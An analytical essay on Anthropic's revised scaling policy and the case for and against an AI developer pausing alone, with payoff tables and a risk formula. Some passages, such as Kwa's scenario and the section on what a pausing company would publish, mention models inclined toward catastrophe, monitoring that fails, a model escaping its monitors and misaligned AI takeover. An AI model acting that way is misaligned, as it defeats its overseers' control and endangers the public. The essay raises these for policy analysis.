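The first version of the policy, in September 2023, sorted models and protections into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet protect.

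Anthropic said it would test a model during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin in effective compute. If a model triggered a warning before the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

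Anthropic said in a footnote that it would measure risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could imagine loosening its rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

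When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. It presented this as an advantage, since a company that can't build its next model until it solves a safety problem has a strong reason to solve it and can use its existing models to help.

That seems to conflict with the third premise, because Anthropic evidently expected a paused company to keep doing useful safety research. The two positions are compatible if the length of the pause matters. A company that stopped for three months would still have models close to the frontier, but after three years it would be studying obsolete ones. So the loss of safety research is a good argument against a pause only if the pause is long.

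In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic still promised that if it lacked the security a model required, it would pause the training of any other model that turned out to be as capable. But this version widened the exception, which no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

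Version 3.0 replaced the promise with two lists, one of measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do and one of measures the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Only the second list includes security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves.

Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. Williams and Freund say the change reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors didn't match it. Now it begins with a lower standard and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

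### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His most striking reason for dropping the promise was its effect on people inside the company.

Under the old policy, models at the next thresholds would have needed protection from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Declaring a threshold reached would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he disliked having to make judgments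 under that pressure.

This account is believable, partly because it doesn't make Anthropic look good. It also casts doubt on every other policy in which a company judges whether its own model has crossed a line that carries a penalty. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty, but Anthropic could instead have given the decision to someone who wouldn't suffer from a pause, such as an outside evaluator. Removing the penalty makes it easier for the company to admit that its model has crossed the line, but it also means that the admission has less effect.

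Some of the pressure remains, because crossing the threshold for automated research can still oblige Anthropic to seek outside review or to delay. Anthropic revised its definition of that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, saying it had proved hard to put into practice. That may be the only reason, but a company trying to avoid the threshold would also revise the definition.

Karnofsky's second reason is what he calls the grey zone, where a developer can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It supported an extensive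 laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

The original plan assumed that there would be a clear moment when a model crossed a threshold, and that Anthropic would then protect its own models and use the evidence to persuade everyone else. But it may be unclear for a long time whether a threshold has been crossed. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm. The main argument for pausing alone is that a costly pause could change minds, and he may be underrating that effect.

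He also thinks people work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He says he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record. Anthropic made real progress on stopping users from tricking its models into helping with weapons, and he doubts that it would have done so without something like the old policy. That goal turned out to be achievable, but complete protection from the best-resourced states was not. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a policy research organisation, which found that the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

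I would expect any promise to work badly if nobody at the company thinks it can be kept.

### The other options Anthropic considered

In explaining this decision, Anthropic came closer than usual to disclosing the alternatives it had rejected. It wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky also considered drafting the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic had to invoke its exception. He didn't think this would have been obviously wrong, but he rejected it because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and because a last-minute change might have sent a worse signal to other companies.

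Williams and Freund describe the choice similarly. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and later use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because using the exception would have given the company an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.

Nobody in this discussion considers promising to pause for a fixed and fairly short time. Karnofsky objects to a pause that might last for years, and his objection is much weaker against something like the six-week delay Anthropic chose later the same year.

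### Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the old promise, and there Anthropic makes its conduct depend on its competitors. The appendix applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
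| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that one of them has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor can't make the argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

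Because of the word "all" in the second row, Anthropic has promised nothing if four competitors have excellent protections and a fifth does not. The promise also depends on strong evidence, which a company rarely has about its rivals' secret models. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which scenario applies. When it doesn't know, no promise binds it, so uncertainty favours continuing.

Anthropic softened this a little in April 2026, adding that the appendix doesn't prevent it from pausing in other circumstances and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It describes the change as mostly a clarification. The new wording is reassuring about Anthropic's intentions, but the company could strongly consider pausing, decide against it, and still have kept its word.

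The appendix may already apply to Anthropic. If Cotra is right that the company seems to have crossed the threshold for automated research, it has a highly capable model and must be in one of these situations. Announcing which one would be a very small burden for the company.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky accepts part of the blame for the anger that followed. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He defends the change by pointing out that the company could always revise the policy, and that its text had always allowed for other developers not keeping similar commitments. He thinks people should judge the new version on its merits, without presuming that any change is a betrayal.

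The 2023 text supports him on the first point. Anthropic wrote that it would probably amend the policy, and it set out a procedure for doing so that required the board's approval. His second point fits the 2024 version much better. In 2023 the company explicitly refused to treat its competitors' risks as an excuse, except in something close to a global emergency. It also told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, such as new safety levels or slightly different tests. A careful reader that year would have concluded that Anthropic intended to pause if necessary, whatever its ordinary competitors did.

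Whether this broke a promise depends on how much weight one gives to the right to amend. I can promise to repay a loan and reserve the right to revise my promises, but my lender would be entitled to feel cheated if I then revised the promise to repay.

Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how much it benefited because people relied on them. The second question seems to me more serious, because a company can withdraw a promise but can't easily give back what it gained from it. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, but he doesn't say how many joined because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky has replied to critics that he has seen few specific accounts of who relied on what. Anthropic could ask its employees whether the promise to pause was a reason they joined.

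Others say they never believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy even slightly. Readers discussed his remark under Mowshowitz's post, and one reasonably asked where he had called the policy empty in advance. Williams and Freund worried less than some others about the lost promise, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But if informed people never expected the company to keep its promise, the promise mostly reassured people who knew less.

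The change also makes Anthropic's new conditional promises, including those in Appendix A, harder to believe, because Anthropic retreated from its earlier one. Anthropic says that its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within a few months. If it did, Anthropic's retreat could lead other companies to weaken their policies too.

### Hardware that piles up

An older argument against pausing is that it would create a "compute overhang", which OpenAI warned about in 2023. Factories would keep making chips during a pause, and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them.

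Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. After a two-year stop, a developer could train a model using four times the computing power of its last one, and nobody would have studied a model in between. People might have learned about a new danger from that model while the danger was still manageable.

This worry is reasonable but often overstated. Faster progress after a pause would normally do no more than bring AI to where it would have been without the pause, so the world would still have gained some time. The main drawback would be less gradual progress. A rule could restore much of the gradual pace by letting developers increase computing power only in small steps when they resume, with tests after each. Anthropic's 2023 rule of testing at every fourfold increase was roughly of this kind. Companies would also order fewer chips if they expected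 a long ban on large training runs, although they would still need many to serve their customers.

More importantly, the overhang argument applies to a pause by everyone. If one company stops alone, its rivals use the new chips as they arrive and the public sees each new model, so no overhang builds up across the industry. The company that stopped could benefit, because it would return with better hardware and whatever it had learned from its rivals' published work. Anyone who believes in a strong overhang should therefore be a little less worried that pausing alone would leave a careful company permanently unable to compete. The company would still need enough revenue to buy the chips and enough staff to use them.

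### Stopping together

People who reject a lone pause usually say they would prefer a coordinated one. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, proposes a detailed scheme. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain kinds of research and development, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. All of them then study the danger and put protections in place, and they resume only when those protections meet an agreed standard.

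Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, each company pauses voluntarily and public pressure is the only enforcement. Companies could instead sign an agreement to pause, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the strongest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

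By June 2026 Anthropic had offered to stop if other developers verifiably did the same. Five months later Amodei wrote that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the offer unless he meant only a permanent or immediate pause. In the same essay he argues for slowing down enough to get through a treacherous period safely. But a rival deciding whether to accept the offer would want to know whether Anthropic hopes it will accept.

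In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed capability thresholds that developers would share, similar to the limits that Altman and Brockman want. One advantage over stopping on an agreed date is that companies further behind could keep working until they reached the limit. But the leader would find thresholds less attractive, because it would have to stop while the others caught up.

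If every developer joined, shared thresholds would remove the fear of losing to a rival that ignores them. It could still be hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, even with full access to its own models. Several competitors would have to agree on when one of them had crossed a shared threshold, and that company would have a strong incentive to dispute the finding, so someone independent would need to decide. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion in version 3.0, which says that third parties should ultimately determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate.

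Checking that everyone has stopped is a separate problem. A large training run is difficult to hide completely because it needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity. Research into better methods needs far less of both, so a company could continue it quietly. Embedded evaluators at every developer would help, since they could see what the staff and the computers were doing. So far only Anthropic has given outsiders that kind of access.

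Anthropic describes the race to powerful AI as a collective action problem. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both would rather hold back together than cheat together, so an enforceable agreement leaves both better off. Karnofsky does not think of the race as a coordination problem and strongly doubts that the present situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies see a rival's pause simply as a chance to win.

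If he is right, the case against pausing alone gets stronger, but the case for the usual alternative, a coordinated pause, gets weaker. Companies that would rather race than stop together won't sign a voluntary agreement, so only governments could impose a pause. Williams and Freund drew the natural conclusion that Anthropic, by its own logic, should campaign harder for strong regulation. Amodei's proposal for a law that would pace the whole frontier partly answers them, but it would have been more convincing if he had made it the same week Anthropic dropped its promise instead of nine months later.

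### An argument that anyone can use

The most obvious weakness of the case against pausing alone is that every company can make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers together create a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the risk would fall only to 19% if any one of them stopped, because the other four would soon do nearly the same work. Each can truthfully say that pausing alone would achieve very little. If all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 20%, which none of them wants, even though most of it might disappear if they all stopped.

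Countries can also use the argument against pausing alone. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a Chinese developer could say that the United States must not build it first.

As its defenders usually point out, the argument works only for a company that is more careful than its rivals, since the second premise is that someone less careful would set the pace if the company paused. SaferAI's scores are some independent evidence that Anthropic is more careful, though they are for a policy it has since replaced. But companies are poor judges of their own carefulness, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI can both believe that their own company is the more careful of the two.

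More troublingly, the argument sets no upper limit on risk. If a rival would build the same dangerous system a month later, a lone pause buys a month, whether the system has a 1% or a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Unlike an absolute standard, a purely marginal one may therefore never require a company to refuse to take part, however great the danger. Many people would think it wrong to build something with a 50% chance of killing everyone, even if somebody else was about to build it. A company that agrees could state the level of risk at which it would refuse.

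Appendix A describes two situations in which the argument against pausing alone would fail, one where the developer has a clear lead and one where its competitors are careful. Critics are therefore slightly unfair to Anthropic when they complain that nobody has said what evidence would defeat the argument. But Anthropic judges whether either situation exists, and it hasn't explained what would persuade it.

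Anthropic could say what evidence would count against each premise. A rival's promise to match a pause of a stated length would count against the first. An independent review that found the nearest rival's protections as good as Anthropic's would count against the second. For the third, Anthropic could list its most valuable safety results of the past year and mark the ones that needed its newest model. If most of them didn't, a pause would set back safety research less than the company claims. The fourth premise depends on a comparison of sizes, so testing it requires the estimates that developers have been reluctant to publish.

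Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could still become the best option, depending on the evidence and the political situation. He objects only to promising one in advance. He has written a private document about the circumstances that he thinks would call for a lone pause, which is almost exactly what critics of Anthropic have been asking for. He says he may turn it into something public.

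## The case for pausing alone

Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could become the best option in some circumstances. Other people think those circumstances already exist. Some of them believe a company must stop even if its rivals ignore the pause, while others want a pause mainly because they expect governments and rivals to react.

### Somebody else would do it anyway

Suppose a prison asks a doctor to help with an execution that she thinks is unjust. She can't excuse herself by saying that another doctor is on call, because any doctor who takes part is responsible for doing so. In a discussion of *When AI builds itself*, one participant applied the same reasoning to AI companies, arguing that a company that races to recursive self-improvement without solving alignment, and defends itself by pointing to bad actors, has become a bad actor too.

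That participant believed such a race would kill everyone, but the moral argument doesn't depend on that certainty. Its only premise is that some chances of mass death are too high for anyone to impose on people who haven't agreed to them, whatever anyone else is about to do. Predictions about rivals therefore can't refute this version of the argument.

The best objection is that many people would think the first doctor right to stay if the other doctor were drunk and the prisoner would suffer far more in his hands. Another participant in the discussion argued similarly that if catastrophe is almost certain, a company should stop, because stopping can't make things worse. But if the probability is in the middle, which the participant put very broadly at 1% to 80%, the company should stay ahead, provided that its better alignment work outweighs the extra speed it brings to the industry. The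 people at risk would presumably care more about reducing the total danger than about keeping one company's conscience clear.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character, makes the most careful version of this reply. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that Anthropic worsens the race and contributes to risky development. He still thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, because it is unusually likely to do useful things that frontier developers are well placed to do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than one with it, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

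Carlsmith was deciding whether to work at Anthropic, which is a different question from whether Anthropic should pause. A paused Anthropic would still exist and could still publish evidence of danger and lobby for laws, and people might take both more seriously. So a defender of continuing has to compare a running Anthropic with a paused one, which would keep much of its value, at least for a while.

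The moral argument also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk from its next model. A developer that puts that risk at one in a million can accept the whole argument and continue development. Critics can cite the 10% to 25% that Amodei once gave, but that estimate covered AI from all developers, not one company's next model.

### Paying to be believed

AI companies have warned about extinction for years while building more powerful systems. Since the warnings cost them nothing, a government could reasonably suspect that they are advertising. A company that paused alone would lose revenue, and it would be much less likely to accept that loss if it didn't believe its own warnings.

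Soon after Anthropic's June 2026 essay, supporters of a lone pause sketched how this might work:

1. Anthropic announces that it will stop work on capabilities for three months and put everything it has into safety, and it lets outsiders verify this.
2. It declares a significant risk that someone will accidentally create an uncontrollable AI, and it asks other companies to stop too.
3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind come under enormous pressure to follow, because Altman and Hassabis have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too".
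4. Politicians conclude that the danger is real and start to regulate. China's government, which has shown some willingness to regulate AI, may be open to serious talks.

Under the plan, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might carry on, but its supporters argue that these companies couldn't catch up much in three months. If they are right, the nearest rivals matter most in a short pause, and the carelessness of the others matters less. That would weaken the premise that the least careful company would set the pace.

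Critics of the plan worry that xAI in particular hardly cares about alignment, and point out that METR had not evaluated its models since Grok 4. Supporters answer that a company close to the lead wouldn't sell so much of its computing power to Anthropic, and that Musk has often called superintelligence very dangerous, so he might cooperate with a serious pause. Neither side knows how good xAI's unreleased models are.

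The main evidence for the signal comes from Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from general release, launching a restricted programme called Project Glasswing instead. Supporters of a pause say governments noticed, citing Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal office for information security, who called for a German AI safety institute. But Mythos was also alarmingly good at hacking, so security officials might have reacted the same way if Anthropic had released it.

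Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for every legal purpose is weak evidence that the market would not punish a pause. Supporters of a pause cite the refusal because it seems to have helped the company more than it hurt. But customers who admired it could keep using the same product, whereas a company that stops improving its product gives its customers a reason to leave.

Another objection is that Anthropic could pause alone only once, and that doing so would be very unlikely to start a global pause. If Anthropic stopped for three months, nobody followed, and it went back to work, rivals would learn that they can ignore it, and its next alarm would be less convincing. That seems to me a reason to wait for strong evidence before pausing, more than a reason never to pause. Supporters ask what the alternative is, and whether anyone really believes that Anthropic will solve alignment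 in time but that whoever overtakes it could not.

Pausing alone has one legal advantage, which is that a company that decides by itself to stop training has made no agreement with a competitor. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has discussed. Publicly inviting competitors to join a pause might raise some of the same questions.

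### A pause that never happened

On 1 April 2026 a writer called Ruby published *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a fictional news report about Anthropic halting its training runs. At least one reader initially took it for real news. It now carries a label saying that it is fiction and that Anthropic had given no sign of planning a pause. The quotations and market losses are invented, so they are not evidence of how investors would behave.

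In the story, Anthropic keeps selling its existing products but stops training new models, with no date for resuming. AI-related public companies lose more than $800 billion in two days. Some of Anthropic's staff start interviewing at OpenAI. A bill to halt data centre construction gains eight new supporters in Congress, five governments call for emergency negotiations, and China's foreign ministry expresses deep concern.

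Ruby wrote a story imagining how the world would react to a pause, to answer the claim that worse companies would move ahead. In the comments, Ruby conceded that the reaction in the story came too quickly and that so many good things were unlikely to happen together. One reader said the story made a pause seem less plausible because it showed how much would have to go right.

The most useful criticism was that the fictional Anthropic gives almost no evidence. It says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate", and the reporter wonders why it stopped. A commenter compared this with OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being consistently candid and never gave a convincing explanation. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The commenter concluded that "you do have to produce the smoking gun" to get powerful people to do something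 unusual.

That episode is also the best reason to take investors and employees seriously as obstacles to a pause. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it couldn't make his removal last. A chief executive who announced a pause without convincing the staff could lose them and their knowledge to companies that are still training. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, might protect a cautious leadership. But Anthropic's investors put their money into a company that was growing very fast.

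Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, offered a more believable version of the story. He assumes Anthropic has had three independent grounds for thinking its models safe: they can't cause a catastrophe by themselves, they aren't inclined to, and monitoring would catch them if they tried. In his version, all three fail at once, and Anthropic's safety researchers verify the failures. The company has a two-month lead, and Appendix A of its policy requires it to delay.

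Kwa expects the company to try every less drastic option before pausing indefinitely. In this scenario, it adjusts the model's internal workings, has three copies of an older model watch each copy of the new one, and retrains the model against the bad goals it has found. Nothing clearly works, and the company loses perhaps $2 billion a day in value. After three weeks, 40% of its staff are working on the problem. When a month of its lead remains, staff are eager to release one of the models whose test results are inconclusive, but Amodei decides to pause indefinitely.

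In Kwa's scenario, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute then check the evidence, and Anthropic shows rival developers that no known technique can fix the problem or even measure it. Amodei testifies to Congress beside someone from the institute, with a draft policy ready. Kwa claims only that sensible government action would then be "at least on the table".

His version is more convincing because the company knows what it is asking for and can show why. It is also much harder to arrange, because the danger has to be obvious before it is too late. Karnofsky's grey zone, in which a developer cannot show whether its model is safe or dangerous, might last until the catastrophe.

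Kwa also imagines Anthropic learning through back channels that other companies have seen similar behaviour in their own models. To make this more reliable, a third commenter suggested a system where chief executives could privately register that they are worried enough to discuss a pause but not enough to pause alone. The system would connect them once at least two had registered. It would be cheap to build and nobody would have to look weak by asking first, but lawyers would need to approve it.

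### The leader as pacemaker

A leading developer may speed up its rivals simply by succeeding. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, is a common example. Researchers elsewhere were already experimenting with similar training, but their companies invested heavily in it only after OpenAI showed that it worked. If OpenAI had not built o1, another company might have taken much longer to make the same investment.

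Followers also copy the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the view that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it, partly because a company can train its own model on a rival model's outputs. A leader that stops gives its followers nothing new to copy. Some people who make this argument have guessed that AGI would arrive five to ten years later if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped. The guess assumes that everyone else is mostly following those three, and all three stopping is a much bigger change than one company pausing alone.

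The main objection to pausing alone is that several companies are close together at the front, so the others would take the leader's place. Customers who want a better model would buy it from OpenAI, which could spend the money on larger training runs. Investors and researchers could also move to competitors, as could chips if Anthropic gave up computing power it no longer needed for training. A company that pauses to slow the race should therefore keep its computing power and use it for safety research.

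Anthropic has held back on its own before. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race to build chatbots began anyway. This is only one case, and Anthropic was a small company at the time, but it shows that a quiet pause may achieve little. Few outsiders knew Anthropic was holding back, so its restraint didn't send a signal either.

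The race argument is strongest when one company is clearly ahead and discovering things that others wouldn't soon find. Anthropic's policy already promises a delay in a similar situation. On this point, the company's critics mostly dispute whether that situation exists.

### Whether the race is worth winning

The case against pausing alone assumes that leading the race is valuable. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this, mainly for states. They ask whether a country serves its own interests by racing, which they define as making decisions about AI mostly out of a desire to reach AGI first. The winner is supposed to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else. They think racers underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

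They list several ways AGI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AI could take over, or whoever controls an obedient one could use it to dominate the world. A country that feared losing the race to AGI could start a war to stop its rivals. Rapid disruptions could bring down one social system after another, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control unintentionally. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which people can't speed up at will.

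Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models, so they will probably have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

The benefits of racing may be smaller than racers hope, because dominating a rival might require a very large lead. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep when spies can steal model weights and a frightened rival can sabotage a data centre. An AI that rapidly improved itself might produce such a lead, but humans would also be less likely to control the result.

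As alternatives, they favour international agreements with verification and enforcement. They are unsure about deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, because the threats could escalate into war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument in a series of two-player payoff tables. The numbers below are one player's payoffs at each step.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races, the other holds back | Both race | It holds back, the other races |
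|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, but in the last row each player does best by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. An agreement is therefore much easier to sustain there, because neither side gains by cheating if it trusts the other to hold back.

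A company that pauses alone is in the right-hand column, where the payoff is never above zero. So the paper supports a lone pause only if pausing changes what rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes others more likely to race too.

They warn readers not to trust the numbers beyond their order, but the last row still shows how much depends on the reaction. Holding back is better when

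5 × p > 1 + 2 × q

where p is the chance that the rival holds back if you do, and q is the chance that it holds back if you race. If a rival would always race against a racer, q is zero, and a pause is worthwhile once it has better than a one-in-five chance of being matched. If the rival's choice doesn't depend on yours at all, you need to think it at least a third likely to hold back anyway.

Some of this applies quite well to companies. The best example is an argument from Carlsmith about capability restraint, the ability to stop or slow AI development. AI stays safe only while its capabilities remain within the range its developer can handle safely. Much safety research tries to detect when a model is about to leave that range, which is of little use to a developer that can't then stop. Anthropic spends heavily on such tests. If it believes that stopping alone is never viable, and its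 rivals won't stop with it, the tests are worth much less than they appear.

A careful company's lead may not give it much control over how AI turns out if others can steal its weights and copy its methods, and that control is the usual reason for wanting the lead.

The claim about private benefits applies poorly to companies. A company can profit from racing without dominating the world, because having a slightly better model than its rival for a few months can earn it billions of dollars. Companies also can't sign treaties or impose sanctions on each other, and they shouldn't sabotage each other's data centres.

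Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. They cited low government investment, talent moving freely between laboratories, and the many frontier models that anyone could download. That may be evidence about states, but researchers changing employers doesn't show that the employers aren't racing. A company deciding whether to pause today is too late to prevent a race from starting, so it has to hope that its rivals would like a way out.

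### Acting as though safety is out of reach

Nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. The precautionary argument is that a company should therefore act as if it were impossible, because wrongly continuing could do far more harm than wrongly stopping. If the company stops and safety turns out to be easy, new medicines will arrive later and some people will die waiting for them, but if it continues and safety turns out to be impossible, everyone may die.

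Anthropic accepted part of this in 2023, when it said that it should assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario and that a nearly pessimistic one might call for a halt. Together, these statements come close to a precautionary case for a pause, although the company was writing about a collective effort and did not say that it would stop alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that it is unwise to choose a course that succeeds only if alignment takes little work, since nobody knows how much it will take.

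Supporters of a lone pause also argue that the world doesn't need Anthropic to be in front in either of two cases. If alignment mostly requires a sufficiently clever AI to work on it, they say, whoever leads will solve it that way, because even a reckless company wants to keep control of its AI. If alignment is extremely hard, any company in the lead will fail, so it doesn't matter which one it is.

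This dilemma leaves out the intermediate scenarios. For example, a company might solve alignment only if it spends an extra six months on it. A careful leader matters most in such scenarios, and Anthropic has said that it mainly wants to improve them. The dilemma is persuasive only to someone who thinks these scenarios are unlikely.

A more basic difficulty is that precaution clearly favors a pause by every company, since nobody would then build the dangerous system, but gives no clear advice to one company acting alone. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI continues, the irreversible outcome is still possible, and a cautious person could reasonably be more afraid with a less careful company in the lead. The precautionary argument therefore depends on the other arguments to show that a pause would slow rivals, or at least persuade them.

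It also needs a rule for ending the pause. *We’re not ready* proposes one for a global halt, under which developers would resume when they clearly knew how to advance a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would stop again before going beyond that. The paper considers it plausible that this series of pauses and small steps should last for decades. A single company that followed this rule while others kept training would probably never return to the frontier. It makes more sense for a company pausing alone to set a date for reviewing whether its pause has changed anything.

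One of Ruby's critics thinks that if Anthropic paused, its safety research would more or less collapse because the company could no longer pay for the computing power. Ruby replied that experiments on existing models probably cost far less than large training runs, and guessed that the company's products might stay competitive for six to twelve months at most. If so, funding is a serious objection to an indefinite pause but a fairly weak objection to a three-month one.

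### What a pausing company would have to publish

Even though a pause would be expensive, Anthropic would still need to explain it, because people can think of other reasons why a company might stop. Sceptics could call it marketing, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds worth buying. A rival could tell customers that Anthropic had run out of ideas. Anthropic would need to publish the evidence that would look different if the sceptics were right.

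| What sceptics might suspect | What the company could publish |
|---|---|
| It is advertising a powerful model | The safety tests that failed, and an outside reviewer's attempt to repeat them |
| It has fallen behind or run short of computing power | Its training plans from before the pause, and an evaluator's comparison of its unreleased model with rivals' products |
| It wants regulations that protect its lead | The rules it proposes, and how they would restrict its own models |
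| It is still training under another name | Evaluators' findings on how it uses its computing power and what its researchers are working on |
| It will resume as soon as the pause becomes painful | Its conditions for resuming, and who outside the company will judge them |

The evidence also has to apply to other developers. If Anthropic showed only that its own model was out of control, OpenAI could answer that Anthropic had trained it badly. In Kwa's version, Anthropic therefore shows that the known safety techniques fail, including those its rivals use. Anthropic should also list the fixes it tried, because otherwise a rival will say it gave up too soon.

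Some of this evidence would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model escaped its monitors could help someone build another that does the same, and another company might want to develop the very capability that frightened Anthropic. Anthropic could show the details to government institutes and safety teams at rival companies, and publish these reviewers' conclusions. But most people would then have to trust the reviewers, so it would help to include some who had doubted the danger.

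Promising to stay paused is harder, because Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause. One commenter on *When AI builds itself* suggested selling outsiders the right to sue, so that anyone who gave Anthropic $100 billion within a week could take it to court if it broke or changed its safety policy in the next five years. The price is presumably a joke, but a similar contract could work. Anthropic could agree to pay an independent foundation a large sum if it resumed training before the agreed conditions were met. The contract would need an exception for emergencies, and someone other than Anthropic would have to decide whether one had occurred.

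## How the decision to pause depends on the estimates

Much of the disagreement about whether one developer should pause alone is about how large the effects would be. Putting those effects into a simple formula makes it easier to see which ones change the decision.

### A formula for pausing alone

Suppose one AI system will be decisive, meaning it is the first one so powerful that the world's fate depends on whether it is safe. If a developer continues, its system will be the decisive one with probability q. If it pauses, that probability falls to p, which may be above zero because the developer could resume in time. The chance of catastrophe is d if the developer's system is decisive and r if a rival's is. A pause might also lower r by some amount s, for example by slowing rivals down or prompting regulation.

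The world's risk is then:

risk if the developer continues = q × d + (1 − q) × r

risk if the developer pauses = p × d + (1 − p) × (r − s)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change in risk that a pause causes:

(q − p)(r − d) − (1 − p) × s

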